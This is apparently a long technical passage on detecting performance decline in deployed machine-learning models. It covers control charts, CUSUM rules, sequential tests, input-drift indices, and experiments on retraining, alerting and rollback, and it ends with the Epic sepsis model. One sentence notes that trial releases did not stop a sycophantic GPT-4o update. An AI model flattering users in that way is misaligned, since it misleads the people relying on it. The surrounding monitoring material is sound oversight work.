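This example assumes for simplicity that the weekly error rates follow a normal distribution. An unchanged model's error rate then exceeds the three-sigma limit about once in 741 weeks, or 14 years, and the two-sigma limit about once in 44 weeks. If the true error rate rises to 10%, the three-sigma limit triggers an alarm after about nine weeks on average, by which time the hospital has made roughly 90 extra errors. The two-sigma limit triggers one after about 2.7 weeks on average, after roughly 27 extra errors. In about one case in ten, the three-sigma alarm would take 20 weeks or longer.

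The normal approximation slightly understates how often the three-sigma limit gives false alarms, because error counts have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. An exact calculation gives about one false alarm in 520 weeks. The rate for the two-sigma limit hardly changes.

Which limit is better depends on how often the model really declines and on the burden of investigating a false alarm. Each time the error rate rises to 10%, the two-sigma limit prevents about 63 errors by firing 6.3 weeks sooner, but it also gives about 1.1 more false alarms a year. That works out to about 57 errors prevented per extra false alarm if such a rise happens once a year, and about 11 if it happens once in five years. The two-sigma limit is the better choice if preventing that many errors is worth one investigation. A hospital doesn't know how often a new model will decline, so it has good reason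 to follow the Global Harmonization Task Force's advice and revise the criteria as evidence comes in.

A small error in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the hospital measured 8% over ten weeks, but the model's true ordinary rate is 8.75%, which is within the margin of error. The three-sigma limit would then give a false alarm about once in 90 weeks instead of once in 741. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A provider that watched 100 hospitals of this size, each with a three-sigma limit, would get a false alarm from one of them about every seven weeks. Charts for small groups of patients within each hospital would add more false alarms and have statistical problems of their own.

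### Adding up small declines

An ordinary control chart judges each week separately. Ten consecutive weeks at 10.5% would not cross the three-sigma limit, although an unchanged model would almost never produce such a run. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess instead:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

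Here Xₙ is the number of errors in week n, and k is the allowance the hospital subtracts each week. The alarm fires when the total C exceeds a limit h. Because k is larger than the usual 40 errors, the total tends to fall as long as the model has not changed. The hospital resets the total to zero whenever it would drop below zero, so that a run of good weeks does not mask a later decline.

In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) sets k halfway between the ordinary level and the level the user wants to catch. To catch a rise from 40 errors a week to 50, the hospital would use 45. (The course's exact formula for error counts gives 44.8.) Suppose the hospital then records 48, 52, 46 and 55 errors over four weeks. No week reaches the 59 errors needed to cross the three-sigma limit. The cumulative total, however, rises to 3, 10, 11 and then 21, so with h at 18 the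 alarm goes off in the fourth week. Bourazas estimates that a change began just after the total was last at zero, which here means the first of the four weeks. Investigators would therefore begin by looking for an update or a change in the data at that time.

The limit h controls how often false alarms occur. Bourazas reproduces an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, under which a limit of about 18 errors gives the hospital as few false alarms as the three-sigma chart. The table compares the three rules, using the normal approximation for all of them.

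| Rule for 500 cases a week, baseline 8% | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 10% | Extra errors by then | Average weeks to detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm above 11.6% (three sigma) | 741 | 9.0 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Alarm above 10.4% (two sigma) | 44 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM with k = 45 and h = 18 | about 741 | 4.4 | 44 | 1.8 |

For the same number of false alarms, the CUSUM rule finds the rise to 10% in half the time the three-sigma chart takes. The advantage is larger for smaller declines. This CUSUM would take about 17 weeks to find a rise to 9%, and the three-sigma chart about 51. Bourazas cites George Moustakides's proof that when a CUSUM is tuned to a particular size of change, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate finds that change faster on average.

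The ordinary chart detects a sudden jump slightly faster than the CUSUM does. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two on single measurements. The CUSUM took 10.4 measurements to detect a shift of one standard deviation in the average, while the ordinary chart took 43.9. For a shift of three standard deviations, the CUSUM took 2.6 and the ordinary chart 2.0. Engineers therefore often run both, which can produce up to twice as many false alarms. The chapter also describes a compromise, the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives the newest measurement the most weight and older ones progressively less.

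After a repair, the hospital has more reason to suspect a fault, since the repair may not have worked. For this situation, the same chapter describes a head start, which means starting the total at half of h instead of zero. In its example, this cut the average time to find a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm fell only from 465 to 430. A hospital could use a head start during the three or six months in which it checks the repair.

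*KAISEN* (2026) tested different CUSUM limits on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with 48 runs at each setting and an artificial shift in every run. With a limit of four standard deviations, there were 59 false alarms and 7 of the 48 shifts were missed. Doubling the limit to eight reduced false alarms to 11 but increased missed shifts to 10, and the average delay for detected shifts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. Even the lower limit missed about one shift in seven, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

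All these figures assume that one week's errors are independent of the next week's. A flu season or a shortage of experienced staff breaks this assumption because it lasts for several weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm once in 200 observations gave one every 38 when neighbouring observations were moderately correlated. The usual remedy is to model the pattern first and chart only the deviations from the model. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives a guarantee for those who can't do this. A p-value is the chance that an unchanged process would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If an alarm fires whenever the p-value is at or below α, the average time to a false alarm is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, however the observations depend on one another. For the hospital's three-sigma limit that is 371 weeks, about half the figure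 for independent weeks. The guarantee applies to charts that use each week's result separately, so it does not cover a CUSUM of raw counts like the one in Bourazas's example.

### Repeated looks at the same model

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every week, an unchanged model would have a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. Statisticians call this the problem of repeated looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate it in a simulation with a test that has a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate held when they looked at the data only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but it soon climbed well above 10% when they looked again each time new data arrived.

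One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% among all the looks, so that each look uses a stricter standard. This keeps the total within 10% but makes the test slow, because it treats each look as new evidence even though most of the data were already in the previous one.

The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas avoids this waste. It begins with an upper bound on the baseline error rate, which allows for the limited size of the baseline sample. As outcomes arrive, it recalculates a lower bound on the current error rate, using a formula that holds at all times simultaneously rather than only at one preset time. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds the upper bound on the baseline plus the tolerance. If the model never declines by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if someone checks the test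 after every case for years. The data may change over time, but the losses must lie within known limits, as they always do when each case is simply right or wrong.

This guarantee is stronger than a control chart's, because any chart eventually gives a false alarm. But this protection against false alarms makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation, allowing for a baseline sample of 1,000 cases added about 2.5 percentage points to the upper bound. With a similar margin and a tolerance of two points, the hospital's lower bound would have to pass 12.5%, so a lasting error rate of 12% would almost never cause an alarm. The hospital could shrink the margin by collecting a larger baseline sample.

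When data may keep changing, the test uses the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a decline. If the hospital's model runs at 8% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 12%, the average passes 10% only after another 100 weeks. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any of them fires. The guarantee then resembles that of a control chart. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm and a new one starts each week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter for more harmful declines.

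A sequential test suits an organisation that must justify every alarm, for example because each one suspends a service. For the hospital, a CUSUM is probably better because an investigation is manageable and a missed decline is dangerous.

### Drift in the inputs

Labels may take weeks to arrive, but inputs arrive at once, so many organisations watch the inputs for drift. The usual measure in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts cases into categories, such as bands of credit score, and compares the share p of current cases in each category with the share q when the bank built the model:

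PSI = the sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero if the shares are identical. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its customary cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people apply these cut-offs without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

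The main criticism is that the cut-offs ignore sample size. Suppose 30% of the hospital's patients were over 65 when the provider built the model, and 40% of this week's 500 patients are. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, yet the index is only 0.04. The index would not pass 0.25 until the share reached about 55%. In small samples, however, the index can reach a cut-off by chance. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten categories from an unchanged population, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that the appropriate cut-off falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories. By the standard approximation, a 5% false-alarm rate with ten categories would need a cut-off of 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.034 for 500.

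Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index is too lax in large samples. They simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1, and only 0.03% of samples of 500 in ten categories reached 0.25. This objection is weaker than the one about small samples, because a true index of 0.1 is on the border between doing nothing and investigating, and Lewis never meant that level to require a new model. The replacement that Potgieter and colleagues propose is useful in either case. The bank states the largest shift it will tolerate in any category, such as five percentage points, and the method calculates a cut-off for the sample size.

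Even a well-calibrated measure of input drift is a weak trigger on its own, because inputs can change without harming the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Their monitoring tool did not respond to several visible distortions that did little damage. It consistently raised an alarm only when the digits were moved to a different position in the image, arguably the mildest change to a human eye. An alarm that responded to any difference in the images would have fired for every distortion.

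A model can also fail while its inputs look the same. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For instance, if new medical guidance makes a certain combination of symptoms urgent, some of the model's answers become wrong even though the hospital's records look the same as before. Software can often detect covariate shift without labels, but correcting concept drift usually requires them.

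*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) tested a trigger that retrained a simple model only when its inputs had drifted far enough. On heartbeat recordings, the trigger did much worse than retraining at every step, with an average loss of 0.32 against 0.13 (lower is better). On three other data sets, it came close to constant retraining or slightly beat it, with far fewer updates. One of those three results is weak evidence for the trigger, because the model had learned almost nothing and so couldn't lose much accuracy by retraining less often. The task was to predict whether the US stock market would rise the next day, and both methods had a loss of about 0.70, while answering "50%" every day would have scored 0.69.

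Rahman and Tabassum combine input drift with measured performance. When drift is moderate, their rule recalibrates the credit model only if its calibration has measurably failed. When drift is severe, it retrains the model whether or not anything has failed. When drift is low, it does nothing, even if performance has collapsed, which leaves concept drift undetected. It would be safer to let a measured decline trigger corrective action by itself, and to treat input drift as a reason to obtain labels sooner. Some input faults, such as the laboratory's change of units, can be identified without labels, and the hospital should act on these without waiting for a measured decline.

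### While labels are missing

Late labels lengthen every detection delay. If the hospital learns outcomes four weeks after the model's output, its CUSUM detects a rise to 10% after about eight weeks instead of four, and the model makes 40 more errors in the meantime. The earliest labels may also be unrepresentative, because patients who get worse quickly receive a confirmed outcome first. An analyst who compares this month's early labels with a complete set from the baseline period could see a decline that isn't there. A better comparison is with baseline labels that arrived just as quickly.

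The hospital could also get labels sooner by paying specialists to review a random sample of recent cases. This detects large failures well but often misses small ones, because with 100 reviewed cases a week, the three-sigma limit is 16%, twice the baseline.

AI labels can supplement a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label a large number of cases and a few human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model examines 2,000 of the hospital's cases and finds errors in 9%. Specialists check another 100 cases and find 11 errors, while the second model finds 8 in the same cases. The second model appears to understate the error rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9% plus three points, or 12%.

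The correction is uncertain because it is based on 100 cases. If the specialists and the second model disagreed on five of them, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points for the specialists' labels alone. A second model that often disagreed with the specialists would add little precision, but it wouldn't bias the estimate, because their labels correct for its average error.

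Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the test's limit on false alarms still holds. In one experiment they gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received, with one human label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the test with human labels alone raised it at about step 800. A method that used no human labels never raised it during the experiment. They allowed a 25% chance of at least one false alarm over the whole time the monitor runs. The hospital's three-sigma chart would reach that chance after about four years.

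### Chatbots and agents

Much of what chatbots do has no single correct answer to use as a label. For example, two good summaries of a contract may have almost no sentences in common. Instead, reviewers usually judge a random sample of conversations as acceptable or unacceptable against a written standard. The share they judge unacceptable can then be plotted on a control chart like an error rate.

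Serious faults in chatbots are often rare, which makes the chart less informative. If 1% of answers are ordinarily unacceptable and reviewers read 500 a week, they will find five on average. The three-sigma formula puts the limit at 2.3%, or 12 unacceptable answers, so even if the rate doubles, most weeks will pass without an alarm. The normal approximation is also inaccurate with so few faults. It predicts one false alarm every 741 weeks, but the exact figure is about one every 190. A company that wants to notice smaller changes has to review more conversations, or sample more heavily from those where it expects faults and allow for this in the calculation.

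AI graders make it affordable to judge far more conversations, but they make mistakes. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are unacceptable, and a grader catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It will reject 6.7% of all answers, and nearly three-quarters of those will be good. If the share of unacceptable answers doubles to 4%, the rejection rate rises only to 8.4%. If the company then switches to a version of the grader that rejects 7% of good answers, the rejection rate rises by about as much again, even though the chatbot has not changed. A company that bases a threshold on an AI grader's verdicts therefore needs to keep the grader's version fixed, regularly compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, and set a new baseline whenever the grader changes.

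The method of Zhang and colleagues includes that comparison. They monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with a second model as grader, and from step 200 they gave the first model questions it could not answer. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, and adding a grader moved it to about step 500. Better graders produced earlier alarms, at about step 509 with the weakest of five and about step 450 with the strongest, GPT‑4.1. The human labels were reliable because these questions had known answers, but when reviewers disagree about what makes a good answer, their disagreement carries over into the correction.

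The standard for judging performance may also change. Afdideh and colleagues use "prompt drift" for changes in how people use a language model, and "alignment drift" for cases where a model stays the same while safety or cultural standards change around it. With alignment drift, a chatbot's score can fall because reviewers have become stricter. Having reviewers periodically regrade some old conversations would distinguish stricter grading from a real decline in performance.

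Some software lets a model decide a case alone when its stated confidence is high enough and passes the rest to a person. That cut-off also needs a safety margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) examined models that choose between options, such as which department should handle a message, when the user wants a promised accuracy on the cases the model decides alone. Cut-offs that appeared just good enough on a sample missed the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that required a statistical margin met it in all 190. But the margin protects only cases like those in the sample. A cut-off calibrated in English met a promised accuracy of 95% in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional settings. When the data drifted and the model got worse, rechecking the cut-off in every period kept accuracy at the promised level most often.

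Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a file system, can be easier to judge than chatbots because a test can often show whether a program runs or a booking exists. But an agent's steps are not independent. If it misunderstands a task at the start, every later step may be wrong. Suppose a company records 500 steps from 25 tasks and finds errors in 8% of the steps. If all the steps within a task succeed or fail together, the company has only 25 independent observations, and the standard error of the error rate is 5.4 percentage points instead of 1.2. The company should therefore set its threshold on failed tasks rather than failed steps, and expect to take longer to find out whether performance has declined.

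## Experiments on when to retrain, alert or roll back

After an alarm, the hospital must choose whether to retrain the model, keep using it while people investigate, or return to an earlier version. Researchers compare policies for making this choice by replaying a stream, a long sequence of cases whose correct answers they already know. They test every policy on the same cases and count the resulting errors and repairs.

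### Alarms against a fixed schedule

Retraining on a fixed schedule did well in 3,933 simulations by Dasari (2026), even though much of that retraining happens when nothing is wrong. *When to Retrain* compared it with retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, or when a statistical drift detector fired. Each policy could retrain about 5, 10 or 20 times. The data were artificial cases, records of network traffic that included attacks, and loans from the lender LendingClub.

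When the model stayed frozen between retrains, the schedule had the best average accuracy on all three data sets. In one set of artificial streams, the correct answers changed suddenly halfway through, and accuracy afterwards averaged 70% with the schedule, 62% with the error threshold, 61% with the detector and 49% with no retraining. When the change was gradual, accuracy with the detector was only 55%, because errors rose too slowly to create a sharp contrast. The alarms did better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that lead could be due to chance.

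The error threshold failed mainly because false alarms used up 66–77% of its retrains before the change happened. But Dasari had chosen a very sensitive threshold, an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases, when the ordinary rate was 23.8%. The standard error for 200 cases is about three percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal, and the policy checked it after every case. The hospital's three-sigma chart is far less sensitive. The experiment is good evidence against letting a sensitive alarm trigger retraining automatically, but weaker evidence against alarms in general.

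Slower retraining even raised this policy's accuracy after a sudden change, from 49% to 72%. Each new model took effect after a delay of 520 cases, and the policy could not start another retrain during that delay, so it still had some retrains left when the change came.

When the model also learned a little from each case as it arrived, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. Dasari therefore recommends building in this kind of learning before refining any trigger. However, the simulations supplied the correct answer for every case immediately, and a hospital would find it very hard to validate a model that changes after every patient.

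### A rule with three responses

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious policy. It retrains only if three conditions hold:

- a drift detector has fired;
- labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases, which begins when the drift seems to have started;
- the model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

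If the detector fires but one of the other conditions fails, the policy sends an alert and keeps the current model. It can still retrain once the missing evidence arrives. To measure the fall in accuracy, it excludes the last 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift. Detectors tend to fire late, so those cases may already include some drift, which would make accuracy before the drift look too low.

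Each retrained model then goes through a trial release, called a canary deployment. It first handles 20% of new cases until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. Meanwhile, the old model keeps making predictions in the background for comparison. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data appear corrupted.

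To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also show some evidence of being better. The test uses only cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model was right in a of these cases and the old one in b, the policy calculates

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and keeps the new model if z is at least 1. With 36 such cases for the new model and 28 for the old, z is 8/8, which is just enough. Two equally good models would reach this level about one time in six, so the requirement is mild.

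After a rollback, the policy pauses retraining. If corrupted data caused the rollback, the pause lasts until 200 cases in a row look clean or 5,000 cases have passed. If the new model simply performed badly, the pause lasts 1,500 cases, but it can end sooner if accuracy drops severely, enough labels are available and the data look clean.

With all this caution, the time from the start of the drift to the end of the trial is about 6,390 cases, or 13 weeks at the hospital's rate of 500 a week.

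### How the three-way policy performed

Sadeghian and colleagues ran the policy on 13 streams. Eight were public data sets, including electricity prices, flight delays and sensor readings of insects. The other five were versions of such data with artificial drift or corruption added. Labels arrived 800 cases late. The six rival policies were:

- never responding;
- retraining every 2,700 cases;
- retraining whenever the detector fired;
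- sending alerts only;
- retraining when the detector fired, with a trial release;
- retraining when the detector fired, but only if the expected gain covered the cost.

Each policy's score was

correct predictions − c × (retrains + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

where c is the cost of one retrain, measured in errors. Sadeghian and colleagues had written down six hypotheses in their project plan, though only their own records show that they did so before the main runs. The central one was that the three-way policy would beat its simpler rivals in most combinations of stream and cost.

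When a retrain was penalized as much as one error, scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the best average score or tied for it on every stream. With that penalty, even hundreds of useless retrains barely changed the score in a stream of several hundred thousand cases.

The three-way policy did better when retraining was expensive. On a stream of forest data, detector-triggered retraining made about 29,000 more correct predictions than the three-way policy, but its retrains and other actions cost as much as about 200 extra retrains. That is about 145 correct predictions per extra retrain, so the three-way policy is better once a retrain costs more than 145 errors do. The three-way policy also made about 135,000 more correct predictions than a model that was never updated, and its actions cost as much as about 80 retrains. It is therefore better than never updating until a retrain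 costs as much as about 1,700 errors.

On four streams, the policy had a clear range of costs in which it beat never responding, scheduled retraining and detector-triggered retraining.

| Stream | Original data | Cost of a retrain, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption followed by sudden drift | Electricity prices | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest data without added drift | Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Added gradual drift | Forest cover | 162 to 1,984 |
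| Added sudden drift | Electricity prices | 237 to 961 |

The four streams come from only two data sets, so this success is narrower than it looks. If the hospital considers a retrain as bad as 100 errors, that value falls within only the first range. The competing policy that weighed benefits against drawbacks was also harder to beat. It scored higher than the three-way policy on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain counted as 10 errors or fewer, and on seven when it counted as 1,000.

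The policy also needs enough time between changes to finish retraining and testing a model. On the four streams where changes came too fast for this, it never clearly beat detector-triggered retraining when each retrain was counted as one error. It did better on two of three streams with enough time, but one of those two results reversed when Sadeghian and colleagues used a different type of model.

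The trial release usually lowered the score. Without it, the three-way policy scored higher on 11 of 13 streams when each retrain counted as one error. Removing the trial removes rollback too, because the policy can roll back only a model that is on trial. But adding a trial release to detector-triggered retraining also lowered the score on 11 streams. On the forest data, about 57 new models per run failed the trial, and Sadeghian and colleagues found that many of the models rejected in their own trials would have been worth keeping.

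This is evidence against trial releases where retraining is cheap and all errors are equally serious. A hospital would use a trial release mainly to avoid a rare but dangerous update, which an average score can easily miss. Even so, the trial reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams. Sadeghian and colleagues planned a more direct test, comparing each new model with its predecessor over the next 5,000 cases, but cancelled it because some streams ended too soon. A trial also catches only the faults it measures. OpenAI's A/B tests, a kind of trial release, did not stop the sycophantic GPT‑4o update.

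The policy did reduce premature retraining. On the stream with sudden drift, it retrained twice per run before the drift began, compared with 17 times for detector-triggered retraining. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the original electricity data also changed over time. An organisation that has to validate every new model by hand may still accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer retrains.

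The separate hold for corrupted data made no difference on the stream meant to test it. Sadeghian and colleagues then built another stream, in which real drift began soon after a period of corruption. A uniform hold of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived in all 30 runs, whereas the separate hold, which ended once the data were clean, had already lifted. Accuracy over the whole stream was 62% with the uniform hold and 67% with the separate one. They chose the timing to produce this problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs.

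An organisation can't simply copy the settings either. Sending 10% rather than 20% of cases to a new model raised the score by about 12,400 on one stream and lowered it by about 2,900 on another.

### When corrupted data look like drift

Many detectors measure only the error rate, which both drift and corrupted data can raise. When the hospital's laboratory changes its units, the model makes more mistakes, as it might if a new disease were spreading. But the patients haven't changed, nor has the relation between their actual blood values and their need for urgent review.

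If the hospital retrains the model on the faulty values, the model learns to compensate for the fault. It may then do worse when someone repairs the data, because it is still fitted to the wrong units. If the records mix old and new units, the model may fail to learn a reliable relation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes consistency checks in which one column of a table should determine another. In the hospital's records, for example, the code for a blood test should determine its unit.

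Not every change in how people record data is a fault. If a hospital permanently adopts a new coding convention, retraining on the new records may be the right action. An attacker may also corrupt data, which calls for a security response.

Sadeghian and colleagues put a data check in front of their drift detector. It checks for missing values, values that stop changing, and averages far outside their usual range. The model still makes predictions for suspicious cases, but the detector excludes those cases. The check caught 99.9% of cases in which random values had replaced the real ones. It caught only 0.5% when the researchers changed the units of some values and removed a few entries, a kind of corruption they had designed to escape the check.

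The trial release was supposed to catch what the check missed. On flight data with the subtle corruption, the policy rolled back a new model in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began. It still scored about 25,800 points lower than detector-triggered retraining, a gap equal to nearly 5% of the stream's 539,383 cases.

This result does not show that retraining on corrupted data is safe. On the same flight data without corruption, the three-way policy lost by even more, about 28,700 points, so corruption cannot explain most of the gap. One likely cause is that the policy trains each new model on fewer labelled cases. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had adapted to the wrong units was never tested on the right ones again. A better test would repair the data partway through and count the errors that followed.

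### Smaller and less frequent repairs

Frequent retraining can harm a model even when the data are sound. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) warns that repeatedly rebuilding a model can make it forget older knowledge it still needs. Three experiments therefore tested ways to retrain less or make a smaller repair instead.

Rahman and Tabassum tested their rule for choosing between recalibration and retraining on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010, then evaluated it separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They measured how well it ranked borrowers by AUC, which is the chance that it gives a borrower who defaults a higher risk than one who repays, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

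| Policy | Average AUC | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 45 |
| Rule based on drift and performance | 0.641 | 12 |

The rule retrained once and recalibrated twice. With a retrain costing 5 units and a recalibration 1, these add up to 7. The total of 12 makes sense only if it also includes the initial training. The rule delivered about 60% of the improvement in AUC that yearly retraining did, for about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that performance varied slightly less from year to year than with yearly retraining, but the margins of error overlap almost completely.

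Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it. They also assumed that every loan's outcome was known by the end of its year, although borrowers can default much later. Yearly recalibration made the predicted probabilities more accurate on average but less steady, since each adjustment relied on a single year's loans. A smaller repair such as recalibration therefore has its own risks if an organisation repeats it automatically.

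Shikhman tested an input-drift trigger that measured how far the inputs had moved since the last retrain. The model was retrained when this distance was more than two standard deviations above its recent average. Where this method performed about as well as constant retraining, it retrained 15% as often on artificial data, about 2% as often on stock market data and 3% as often on visits to a Wikipedia page.

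The trigger did badly on heartbeat recordings, where it retrained at only 1.5% of steps. Shikhman attributes this to large variation between patients, which hides the changes that matter for telling normal beats from abnormal ones. The trigger may also miss slow, steady drift in the inputs, because the recent average rises with the drift and the distance never stands out enough to cause a retrain.

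In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) used a contextual bandit to learn when to update a model that predicted which of 120,000 flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an action from a description of the current situation and adjusts its choices according to the reward it gets. The bandit updated the model after 1.6% of batches, and these updates took 0.27 seconds in total. Updating the model once every ten batches took 2.3 seconds.

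The bandit also had the best F1 score, which combines the share of late flights the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. It scored 0.21, against 0.17 for the schedule and 0.15 for a drift threshold. But the model was almost useless under every policy. Valli V and Ji report that 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have scored about 0.30. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a bandit can keep a good model working.

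Valli V and Ji's bandit updated the model about eight times when it was rewarded for improving F1, compared with about 169 times when it was rewarded for improving overall accuracy. Despite the extra updates, the accuracy reward led to a lower F1. An organisation that automates the decision to retrain therefore has to choose the reward as carefully as the threshold.

### Handing cases to people

All the policies so far keep the current model in use until a replacement is ready. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) added the option of passing cases to people. Its controller regularly obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the controller can make small repairs such as recalibration. If the bound is above the limit, the controller hands cases to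 people and prepares to roll back or retrain the model.

Here the model may continue only if there is strong evidence that it is accurate enough, whereas the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that a model has become too inaccurate. Suppose the hospital sets an error limit of 12% and finds eight errors in 100 sampled cases. By an ordinary calculation, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%, so people would have to take over even if the model had not changed. With 40 errors in 500 cases, the highest plausible rate would be about 10% and the model could continue.

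Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from several hospitals, with an error limit of 20%. The controller had no safety violations and a total cost of 24.6 units. Scheduled retraining had nine violations and a cost of 41.5, while raising alarms without acting on them had 46 violations and a cost of 3.2. Removing the upper bound reduced the controller's cost to 18.7 but led to seven violations.

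The result depends on the penalty assumed for asking a human for help. Lamaakal and colleagues set it at 0.3 units for each handoff to a human and 12 for each retrain, so 40 handoffs counted as much as one retrain. In a hospital short of doctors, a handoff could warrant the largest penalty of any option.

### What replayed data leave out

Replayed streams are good at exposing flaws in a policy, such as a threshold that uses up its retrains on false alarms. With artificial drift, researchers also know exactly when the change began, so they can measure delays and false alarms. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, real data lacks this information, so studies of drift detectors depend almost entirely on artificial streams. Such streams can't show how often each kind of change happens in practice, and the ranking of policies depends heavily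 on those frequencies.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* uses records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto and reports that updating models when drift appeared significantly improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. This supports updating after a large, real change, but results from a pandemic are poor evidence of how a policy handles the small declines and false alarms of an ordinary year.

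The scoring also leaves out much of what matters to a hospital. Sadeghian and colleagues gave every error the same weight, and they acknowledge that the rankings might change if missed cases and false alarms were weighted differently. They also warn that decisions based on overall accuracy can harm particular groups, and that a rollback can bring back the faults that prompted the retraining.

The simulations of Sadeghian and colleagues also leave out human responses. Each alert carries a penalty but nobody acts on it, so the alert-only policy makes exactly the same predictions as doing nothing. In the hospital, an alert might lead a doctor to reread the unflagged records or an engineer to find the change of units. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the value of alerting people.

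The simulations also leave out legal duties. When retraining is expensive enough, a policy that leaves a failing model in use scores best. But once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, a hospital with reason to think that a high-risk model presents a risk will have to suspend it, however much retraining costs.

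## Performance decline in systems in use

Replayed data can't show how long an organisation takes to notice a failing model or what its staff do next. One of the best-documented cases from practice is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

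### Sepsis alerts from 2018 to 2026

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.63, which is much worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) repeats these two percentages.

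This result doesn't show that the model had declined, because Michigan's researchers compared its performance with Epic's figures rather than with an earlier measurement of their own. It may never have worked well at Michigan. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers disagreed with Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Retraining on recent patients may help a model that has drifted, but it won't help much if the labels still come from billing codes.

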